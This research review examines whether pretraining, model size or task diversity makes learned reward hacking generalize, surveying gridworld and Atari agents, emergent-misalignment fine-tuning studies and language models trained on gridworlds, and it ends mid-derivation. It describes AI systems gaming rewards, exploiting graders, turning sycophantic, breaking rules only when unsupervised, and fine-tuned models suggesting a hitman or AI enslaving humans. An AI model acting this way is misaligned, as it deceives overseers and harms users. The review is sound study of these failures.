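# Pretraining, model size or task diversity: what makes learned reward hacking generalize

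## Reward hacking, its generalization and the three candidate explanations

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that scores highly on a reward as written but fails the task the designer intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system makes its own attempts at a task and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned more reward. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, and training may then teach the system to raise that measurement without doing the intended task.

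Researchers have collected examples of reward hacking by game-playing and simulated agents for years, and these agents typically exploit only the environment that contains the flaw. Some language models, after training on one flawed reward, go on to exploit others, and a few begin to give harmful or deceptive answers in conversations unrelated to the training. Language models differ from the older agents in at least three ways. They go through pretraining, a very large first stage of training in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a broad corpus. They are also much bigger and train on far more varied tasks. Nobody has yet settled which of these differences makes reward hacking spread. The answer affects whether developers should change the pretraining corpus, expect worse from each larger model, or take more care over each new training environment.

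### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied a simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells, four holding dirt and one holding a disposal bin. The robot has six actions: four moves, a vacuum action that picks dirt up or drops it in the bin, and an action that lays a rug over the dirt. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the training reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor reads as clean, including those where a rug covers the dirt. Osei trained a small neural network on changes in that count, with a little extra reward for moving towards the dirt or the bin. After 500 episodes of 40 steps, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count. It used the rug twice and delivered nothing to the bin, so its score for real cleaning was 0.

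Two scores are at work here. The observed reward is the one the agent trains on (the sensor's count), and the hidden reward is a separate score of what the designer wanted (dirt in the bin), which the agent never sees. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the gap between two such scores into a formal condition. Let π stand for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let O(π) and H(π) be the observed and hidden reward it collects on average. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

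O(π) < O(π′) and H(π) > H(π′).

In Osei's grid, a robot that bins two heaps and ignores the others ends with an observed reward (O) of 22 and a hidden reward (H) of 2, while a robot that covers all four ends with O = 24 and H = 0. Training that moves from the first policy to the second therefore raises the observed reward but reduces the hidden one to zero. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, when every randomised policy is allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Designers should therefore expect rewards to be exploitable normally, which makes it more important to know what a system learns from exploiting one.

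Other papers define reward hacking differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, such as bugs that let an agent skip the challenge, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. This report counts exploiting either kind of flaw as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test, under which the trained policy must earn less hidden reward than some base policy. This test works well when there is a competent starting point, such as a language model that has already learned to write programs, but badly for an agent trained from scratch, meaning from random weights with no earlier training stage. An untrained delivery robot delivers almost nothing, so a trained one that delivers nothing is hardly worse by comparison.

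### Three outcomes that can come apart

"Generalization" refers to several different things in this literature. One is exploit transfer, the reuse in a new task of a trick learned in training. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on programming exercises, but the grading program has a bug that lets any submission pass if it exits early with a success code. The model learns to write such submissions. The developer then gives it statistics problems that are worded quite differently but marked by the same faulty grader, and the model uses the same trick on them.

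Next the developer asks for essays and awards points for each word from a fixed list. Stopping early earns nothing here, so a model that has learned only to stop early writes an ordinary essay. If the model instead packs the essay with listed words, and does so more readily than it did before the training, it shows general reward hacking, which is a greater tendency to look for and use new exploits in tasks unlike the training tasks.

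Finally, the developer asks for advice about a noisy neighbour, with no score attached. If the model recommends poisoning the neighbour's dog, it shows emergent misalignment, which means harmful or deceptive behaviour in unrelated settings after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. These outcomes need not occur together. The model may have learned only a rule tied to one feature of one grader, such as "when a success code determines the mark, stop early". That rule would carry over to the statistics problems but would not affect the model's essays or its advice about neighbours.

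Experiments have produced intermediate cases. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against a test program with three known weaknesses. When they blocked some of the weaknesses, the model switched to whichever still earned reward. This is more flexible than one fixed habit, but the model still exploited only programming weaknesses that were available in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found wider generalization. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two behaviors share no technique, so this comes closer to general reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether the training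 also leads to harmful conduct where there is no score to win.

Beigi and colleagues measured how well a model understood the grader at successive points in training, and found that this measure rose along with misalignment on tests outside programming. Two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, so general hacking could be a step towards emergent misalignment or a separate product of the same training.

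### The insecure-code experiment

The founding experiment on emergent misalignment used supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained model to imitate example answers, and involved no reward. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with a code-only reply that contained an undisclosed security hole.

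The model learned the narrow task, writing insecure code for more than 80% of programming requests held back from training. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled multiple answers to each. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and screened out incoherent ones. On average, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and in some answers it said that AI should enslave humans.

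Several control experiments in *Emergent Misalignment* narrow down the cause. Models trained on the same requests with secure code showed no such effect, so programming practice alone does not explain it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests became more compliant without becoming broadly misaligned. In the most informative control, the "educational" one, Betley, Tan and colleagues kept the assistant's 6,000 replies and rewrote only the users' messages, so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Six training runs on this version produced no misalignment in the main evaluations.

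Both groups of models imitated identical code, so the code alone cannot be enough to cause the harm. Betley and colleagues propose that the assistant's perceived intent matters. Slipping a security hole into an unsuspecting user's program is deceptive, whereas writing the same lines for a teacher is helpful. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation, that a request for bad code makes the code less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced some misalignment, which fits the intent explanation poorly. It suggests that the model "perceives" malign intent even in these data, which is possible but makes the idea of perceived intent harder to test.

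*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the educational control, then changed the test questions to resemble the training data by adding that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, appeared aligned on the plain questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the classroom wording, averaged over seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the classroom wording. The original result therefore holds up for GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues used, but in GPT-4.1 the educational framing limited the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data without removing it. A good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that misalignment hasn't spread, and this applies to every negative result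 in the field.

### Three claims about cause

The pretraining hypothesis is that a model learns concepts during pretraining that narrow fine-tuning can then change. A broad corpus contains a lot of text about liars, cheats and villains, and a network that learns to predict it will form internal representations of them. Fine-tuning on insecure code only has to strengthen one of these representations. Because that representation affects many kinds of text, the model's behaviour changes in many contexts. A network without it would have to learn an exploit only as a sequence of actions.

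Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, nearly state this account when they propose that models acquire features for misaligned characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning amplifies them. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of such features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination. An earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), identified a "toxic persona" feature whose activity rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They found that harm is greatest on test prompts that were close to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The two explanations differ on what fine-tuning changes, but both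 place the cause in representations the model already had. Most of the models Li and colleagues measured had also been trained as chat assistants, so their result does not show that pretraining alone is responsible.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that a model's prior knowledge determines how broadly it generalizes from training. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" answers in capital letters and "Bob" in Spanish, then used prompts that relied on these associations to limit what further training would teach. The prompts worked only after the model had learned the associations. The experiment tested capitalization and Spanish rather than reward hacking, and the model's knowledge came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Synthetic document fine-tuning, or continued training on invented articles, applies the same idea to reward hacking by teaching a model about possible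 hacks before it encounters any.

The size hypothesis holds that generalization depends mainly on the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. (Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on each input, so their total and active parameter counts differ.) In one version, a larger network forms sharper concepts, so a training update affects "deceiver" more and related concepts less. In the other, a larger network is better at inferring from a set of examples what sort of author would have written them. The educational control fits this second version, since a model must take account of the user's request to treat the two datasets differently. Betley and colleagues saw misalignment in GPT-4o but not in the smaller GPT-4o-mini, though a co-author commented under their summary that this left misalignment in open models unexplained. A larger network might instead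 generalize less, because it has more room to store "write insecure code, and otherwise carry on as before" as an isolated exception.

The task diversity hypothesis is an argument about cost. Suppose training covers *n* tasks, each with a different flaw, and that learning a separate trick for each costs *c*. Suppose also that a general strategy, which is to work out what the grader checks and supply only that, costs *G* to learn and then a smaller amount *s* to apply to each task. The general strategy is cheaper when

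*G* + *ns* < *nc*, that is, when *n* > *G* / (*c* − *s*).

With *G* = 20, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the crossover comes after 40 tasks. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the quantities. The argument also requires the flaws to differ between tasks. If one trick works in all *n* tasks, the system can learn it once and has no reason to learn anything more general, however varied the tasks look. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a similar shift from a local shortcut to "portable proxy optimization", in which a model comes to treat the evaluator as something distinct from the task. The language-model experiments it cites for this shift used pretrained models, so they cannot show the effect of task variety alone.

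The diversity hypothesis concerns the variety of the reward-hacking examples used in fine-tuning and of the environments used for reinforcement learning. The pretraining corpus can also be diverse, and pretraining can also be seen as practice at an enormous number of small tasks, in which case the pretraining and diversity hypotheses begin to overlap. Testing whether the content of the corpus matters would separate them. If variety matters rather than content, reward hacking should generalize just as much after pretraining on an equally varied corpus that contains nothing about deceit.

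The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if it is the whole explanation. The large network trained from scratch learns a single task, and the small pretrained model trains on examples of a single exploit.

| Hypothesis | Small pretrained model | Large network trained from scratch | From-scratch agent trained on many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Hacking can spread, and so can misalignment, if the corpus conveyed the relevant concepts | The exploit stays local, whatever the parameter count | Tricks may transfer between similar tasks; no emergent misalignment |
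| Size | Little spread of any kind | Wider spread than in a small network with the same training | Spread depends on the size of the network; extra tasks add nothing |
| Task diversity | Little spread, because one exploit gives no reason to learn a general strategy | The exploit stays local | General reward hacking on new tasks, provided the flaws in training differed |

Each hypothesis explains some outcomes better than others. The cost argument explains why a system might learn to study graders, but not why it would recommend a hitman. Pretraining could explain that recommendation, since characters who cheat and characters who kill appear in the same stories. The causes may also combine, so that the effect requires pretraining and grows with model size. In that case, a small pretrained model would show a weak effect and a large network trained from scratch would show none.

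### Why a game-playing agent and a language model make a poor comparison

The question arises from comparing an agent like Osei's robot with a model like GPT-4o. The robot's network has no pretraining, two hidden layers of 128 units and one task. GPT-4o has pretraining, far more parameters and training on many tasks. If each of the three variables could only be present or absent, there would be eight possible kinds of system, and this comparison covers only two of them, the one with none of the variables and the one with all three. Any of the three, or any combination, could explain the difference. More examples of the same two kinds, such as a hundred more game agents, would not help separate the causes, because the other six kinds would remain untested.

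Other differences accompany those three, including the interface. A language model receives every task as text and responds in text, so a lesson from programming can directly affect a conversation about marriage. Two video games may have different controls and different forms of input, so an agent that failed to carry an exploit from one to the other might have been held back by the interface alone.

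After pretraining, language models are usually trained to take on the character of a helpful assistant, and emergent misalignment looks like a departure from that character. Betley and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment requires this training by fine-tuning the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on secure code. This counts against the view that assistant training is required, though the evidence is somewhat ambiguous. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a programming task, and they warn that insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart there.

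The last difference is opportunity. What a model does can differ a good deal from what it has learned, because even among language models a trained tendency appears in action only where the surroundings offer something to exploit. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) placed models trained on examples of reward hacking in a text-based household game with exploitable features. A Qwen model trained on a mix of hacking and other examples took exploiting actions at a rate of 0.450, well above the rate for the version trained on hacking alone, even though the hacking-only version had the highest internal signal of reward hacking.

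The network controlling Osei's robot takes in 126 numbers that describe one small grid and chooses among six actions. Osei trained and tested it on a single layout and makes no claim about others. Moving the dirt and checking whether the robot still reaches for the rug would be a modest test of exploit transfer. Testing for general reward hacking would require a different task with a different flaw, which the network cannot take as input. Emergent misalignment would require some means of deceiving or harming somebody, which the robot lacks. The robot would behave the same way in this setup whether it had learned a broad disposition to cheat or only a habit with rugs, so the absence of wider misbehaviour is not evidence for either.

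## Agents trained from scratch on a single task

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but most players see the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

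The researchers had picked CoastRunners for an internal benchmark of racing games, so they presumably had other courses available, but their post covers only this game and doesn't report testing the trained agent on another. The post mentions transfer only as a possible remedy, because a system trained on many similar games might infer that the point of a race is to finish it. OpenAI adds that such an inference could also go wrong, for instance if many games taught an agent that leaving the road carries little penalty and it then drove somewhere with higher stakes.

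*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 such examples. In one, the reward for stacking a red Lego block on a blue one depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Each example records what an agent did only in the environment where somebody noticed the problem, so the collection cannot show that an agent's exploits stay confined to one environment.

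### The gridworlds of 2017

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) produced similar failures on purpose. They built a set of grids, none larger than 10 by 10 cells, and in several of them made the observed reward differ from the hidden one. They trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units.

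The Boat Race grid is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent moves around a ring-shaped track, earning 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and losing 1 point for every step. Stepping onto an arrow tile and back takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so an episode of 100 steps yields about 50 points, the same as completing laps as intended. The hidden reward is clockwise minus anticlockwise movement, which is roughly zero for an agent that steps back and forth.

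In the Absent Supervisor grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and the shortest route crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only when the supervisor is present. The hidden reward always deducts the 30 points for crossing, because the designer wants the agent to take the long route even when unsupervised. A third grid rewards the agent for each tomato plant that looks watered, and contains a bucket that makes every plant look watered to the agent while it stands in the bucket's cell.

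Both algorithms learned to exploit all three grids. They moved back and forth on the track, took the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, and used the bucket instead of watering the plants. The agent in the supervisor grid had 200 hidden units and had never processed text. To learn to break the rule only when unwatched, it needed only to associate one feature of the grid with a penalty. Similar behaviour in a language model, however deceitful it looks, is therefore not enough to show that the model has drawn on a concept of deceit from its pretraining.

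Leike and colleagues trained agents on each grid separately and did not test whether an exploit learned on one grid appeared on another. Such a test would have been fairly easy, since the grids share the same four movement actions and a similar numerical encoding. The researchers could have changed the shape of the boat track or moved a boat-race agent to the tomato garden. They had little reason to do either, because they wanted to provide test problems for safer algorithms. The common view that classical agents' exploits "stayed local" accurately describes what researchers recorded, but these three works did not test whether what the agents had learned would generalize.

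### What happened as the networks grew

Krakovna and colleagues suggested that a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested a version of this idea by training agents of many sizes on the same flawed rewards. None of the agents were pretrained, so this is the main evidence on the effect of size alone.

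They used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of one or a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a slip road joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In an epidemic simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing, which has five stages. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. The third is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. In the fourth, the agent doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

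Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for these environments and sorted them into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. An "ontological" reward uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with a scope flaw measures only part of the system. The table shows the results for each reward as the networks grew.

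| Environment | Flaw in the observed reward | Type | Did hidden reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
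| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

The researchers varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks ended with less hidden reward. For four of those five, the drop was abrupt. Networks below a certain size behaved acceptably, but larger ones followed a different strategy that earned more observed reward and much less hidden reward. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition.

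The clearest case is the highway merge, where the designer wants short journeys but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to bring their car onto the highway, which slowed the traffic behind it a little. Larger networks stopped their car on the slip road and left it there, which increased the reward but sharply raised the average commuting time because the stopped car never arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 cars and that merging slows all of them to 25 metres per second. If one car stays put and the other 19 travel at 30, the average speed rises to 28.5.

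The epidemic and insulin results are harder to interpret than the merging result, where a car that never merges has failed at the ordinary task. When the epidemic reward ignored how unpopular restrictions might be, larger networks imposed them earlier than smaller ones, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The hidden reward penalized this because the public may dislike restrictions imposed before it sees many people falling ill. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and by that measure the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, though many doctors would prefer it. In both tasks the larger networks did better at what the reward described, and the result counts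 as reward hacking only because the designer also wanted something the reward left out.

Increasing network size can also help, as it did in the game Riverraid. One reward in that game was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the hidden reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them collect the survival reward without flying.

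Network size was one of four things that Pan and colleagues varied, and the other three gave broadly similar results:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, and then the hidden reward declined as training continued. Making the network larger had not had this effect with the same reward.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. When they made the steps finer, the observed reward stayed about the same and the hidden reward fell.
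- **Quality of observation.** More testing in the epidemic simulator gave the agent a better picture of infections. The observed reward hardly changed and the hidden reward fell slightly.

In most cases, the observed and hidden rewards were strongly and positively correlated across the agents' behaviour, so a bad choice of reward does not easily explain the reward hacking. Across the four environments, the only negative correlation was in the merge with average speed as its reward. The correlations were weaker in trained agents than in agents at an early stage of training, which is expected if training moves an agent towards situations where the two rewards diverge.

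These experiments show that more capacity can make reward hacking worse without any pretraining, although it did so for only five of the nine rewards. All the networks were tiny by the standards of language models. For the speed-based merge reward, the network the researchers chose as an example of acceptable behaviour had a single hidden layer of four units. Pan and colleagues also scored every agent in the environment where it had trained. They therefore measured how much agents hack but didn't test the size hypothesis, which is about how far hacking spreads.

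They do reveal a difficulty for anyone who wants to test it. Suppose a large model and a small one both train on a flawed reward, and the large one then exploits more flaws in a new task. Training may have given it a stronger general tendency to hack, or it may simply be better at finding exploits, as the larger networks were in the merge task. A fair comparison of sizes would therefore need a control at each size that had trained on a sound reward. The increase over that control would measure the spread. ("Comparisons across model sizes" returns to this problem in pretrained models.)

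### Small changes to a familiar game

These agents would probably have failed at everything in a new environment, including their exploits. One of the 2017 gridworlds tests agents on a changed environment. An agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then faces a version with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the altered grid and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. The reward in this grid has no flaw to exploit, so the test shows only a failure to transfer ordinary skill.

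Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a much larger test with HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games. They edit the game's memory while it runs to recolour objects, freeze enemies or remove hazards. Most of the changes make the game easier, so if an agent does badly at crossing a road where all the cars have stopped, added difficulty cannot be the reason.

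The agents had trained only on the original games. To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated a performance change,

PC = [(*M*′ − *R*′) − (*M* − *R*)] / |*M* − *R*|,

where *M* is the agent's score on the original game, *R* is the score of random play, and the primes mark the same quantities on the modified game. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent has become no better than random play. The best of the pixel-based agents used an algorithm called IMPALA, and its performance fell by more than 50% on 10 of 15 games. The other pixel-based algorithms did worse. Human volunteers practised each original game for 10 to 15 minutes before trying the modified one, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15.

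The agents' trouble comes partly from the cues they learned to use. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the opponent's position is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learned to rely on it. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent, agents that had seemed to be tracking the ball missed it.

Changing a game's colours is an even better test of whether an exploit transfers. An agent that plays from pixels learns which actions to take in response to patterns of brightness on the screen. If the CoastRunners agent plays this way, its exploit is a set of responses to how that particular lagoon and its targets look. Recolouring doesn't change the game's rules, layout or reward, so the exploit would work as well as before, but an agent that no longer recognises the targets cannot carry it out. A different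 game changes the colours, shapes, layout and perhaps the controls all at once, so an agent that fails after recolouring could hardly transfer its exploit to another game.

In these agents, ordinary skills fail as easily as exploits when the environment changes, so an exploit's failure to transfer is not evidence about reward hacking in particular. A fair test needs an agent that keeps at least some ordinary skill in the new environment. Blüml and colleagues found that agents given a description of the objects on the screen, instead of raw pixels, coped well with colour changes, though they also lost much of their performance when the gameplay changed. IMPALA agents had large losses on the modified games but still averaged above expert human level. Either kind would suit a transfer experiment better than a standard pixel-based agent.

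The closest thing to such an experiment uses the game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo must climb to her captured joey. She also earns points for punching the monkeys that attack her, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents favour killing enemies over rescuing the joey. An earlier paper on the same software, *HackAtari* (2024), removed the dangers from Kangaroo and from Donkey Kong. People could then walk safely to the end of the level, but agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, had not learned to do so because they had never been rewarded for it in training. Learning to collect points had therefore not taught the agents the intended task. The experiment didn't test whether they would use the exploit elsewhere, because removing the monkeys also removed the exploit. Keeping the monkeys but putting them in a different building would have been more informative.

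### The same gridworlds for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the old gridworlds as text. They drew each grid with ordinary characters and asked the model to reason about its position and choose one of four moves. Their episodes last 50 steps instead of 100, so stepping back and forth in Boat Race earns at most about 25 points.

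The first test used four large models with no training on the task: GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. One of the Qwen versions, called Thinking, reasons at length before it answers. The table gives average observed reward, then average hidden reward.

| Model | Absent Supervisor | Boat Race | Tomato Watering |
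|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward hacking appears without training. At the end of one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells, and it continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. In Absent Supervisor, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

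The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, however. The prompt didn't mention the rewards or the goal, and the models received no score as they played, so a model that crosses the yellow tile may just be taking the shortest path to a cell marked "G". GPT-5-mini's average hidden reward in Boat Race was higher than its observed reward, the reverse of what reward hacking normally produces. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so some of its failure came from not knowing the task. The Thinking version still did better with no instructions. High scores can also be misleading. On a grid that tests whether an agent avoids being shut down, the Thinking version earned a high hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

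The training experiments are better evidence because the observed reward did shape behaviour in them. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an earlier Alibaba model, with reinforcement learning. The models had 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts from the same starting point and strengthens those that earn more than the rest. Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum. In Boat Race, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged −24 observed and −23 hidden. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had learned to step back and forth on an arrow tile almost perfectly, which earned each of them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

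In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, but the researchers ran short of compute and stopped its training on both of these grids before it had converged. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the two rewards as narrower for the larger model, but on these rounded figures it is 15 at both sizes.

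A model that always took the shortcut would lose 30 points in half of its episodes, an average of 15, so it could not score above 35 even with no deduction for steps. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 25 is consistent with that habit. The larger model scored 40, so it must often have taken the long route when the supervisor was present. Its gap of 15 also matches taking the shortcut in every unsupervised episode. The larger model therefore seems to have learned to break the rule only when unsupervised, as A2C and Rainbow had in 2017. Its hidden reward is higher because it responds more to the supervisor's presence, not because it behaves better when the supervisor is absent.

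Çağatan and Zhao attribute these outcomes to the models' "initial competence". An untrained network explores by moving at random, but a language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest source of reward, so its early attempts are purposeful and similar to one another. If one attempt finds the shortcut, it scores better than the more varied attempts in its group, and GRPO strengthens it. On this account, pretraining shortens exploration, so the model settles on the easily found exploit before it has tried the safe route.

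The researchers tried several ways to prolong exploration. A version of the algorithm that judges individual steps made no difference, nor did showing the model its last 10 moves instead of 2. A prompt that encouraged the model to visit new areas delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. A small bonus for keeping the model's choices random had no effect in the grids where models had been failing, and a larger one made its output incoherent.

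A simpler explanation for why these measures failed in the two grids with flawed rewards is that more exploration can't fix a reward that is at least as high for the exploit as for the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, laps earn no more observed reward than stepping back and forth, as the Thinking version's 24.1 for near-perfect laps confirms. A model that explored thoroughly would discover laps but have no reason to prefer them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns the most reward whenever the supervisor is away. The low scores before training also suggest that "competence" overstates what these models could do at the start.

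The idea fits better in a third grid, Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. Smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode so that they stopped losing a point per step. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, but the models settled on walking into the water too early to find that better policy. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably, but this result was not consistent across runs.

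The models' hidden reward was higher after training than before in both Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, so they do not count as reward hackers under the stricter test in *Correlated Proxies*, though they do under the definition used here.

Two-layer networks with no pretraining in 2017 and a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters arrived at the same exploits. The comparison is suggestive, even though the algorithms, episode lengths and form of input differ. These particular hacks require neither pretraining nor large size, and neither prevented them. However, this concerns how an exploit arises within one task. Çağatan and Zhao trained and scored the models on each grid separately, so they did not test transfer between gridworlds. They name transfer to coding agents and tool-using agents as an important next step.

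Their text version would make a transfer test much easier than it was for the older agents. All the grids use the same prompt and the same four moves, so a model trained on one can attempt any of the others unchanged. Researchers could take the Qwen model that learned to step back and forth in Boat Race and put it in the tomato garden, along with a copy trained instead on a version of Boat Race that rewards only completed laps. If the first model went to the bucket more often than the second, that would be evidence of general reward hacking, since the two exploits have no moves in common. Researchers could then repeat the test with a network trained from scratch on the same text to begin to show what pretraining contributes, provided that the network could first learn to play on more than one grid.

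## Training from scratch on many tasks

Training an agent on one task does little to encourage strategies that would help it with another. The task diversity hypothesis predicts that enough variety in training will produce general strategies, even in a network never trained on text. Experiments on ordinary skills support this prediction, though certain aspects of the tasks have to vary. There is no such evidence for reward hacking, because none of the experiments in this section trained a network on many exploitable rewards and then tested it for hacking on new tasks.

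### A threshold in the number of tasks

In the cleanest experiment on task variety, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on linear regression (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023). Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The network receives a sequence of 16 pairs, each with an input **x** (another eight numbers) and a target *y*, which equals **w**·**x** plus random noise. It has to predict each target from its input and the earlier pairs. The network's weights stay fixed while it reads a sequence, so it must work out the task from the examples alone, which researchers call in-context learning.

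Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew *M* task lists at random, and every training sequence used one of them. This let them change the number of tasks without changing the total amount of training. They call this stage pretraining, but the networks started from random weights.

A network can do well on the training sequences in two ways. One is to memorize all *M* lists, check how well each fits the examples so far, and average them with more weight on those that fit better:

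**ŵ** = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ **w**ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−*E*ₗ / 2σ²).

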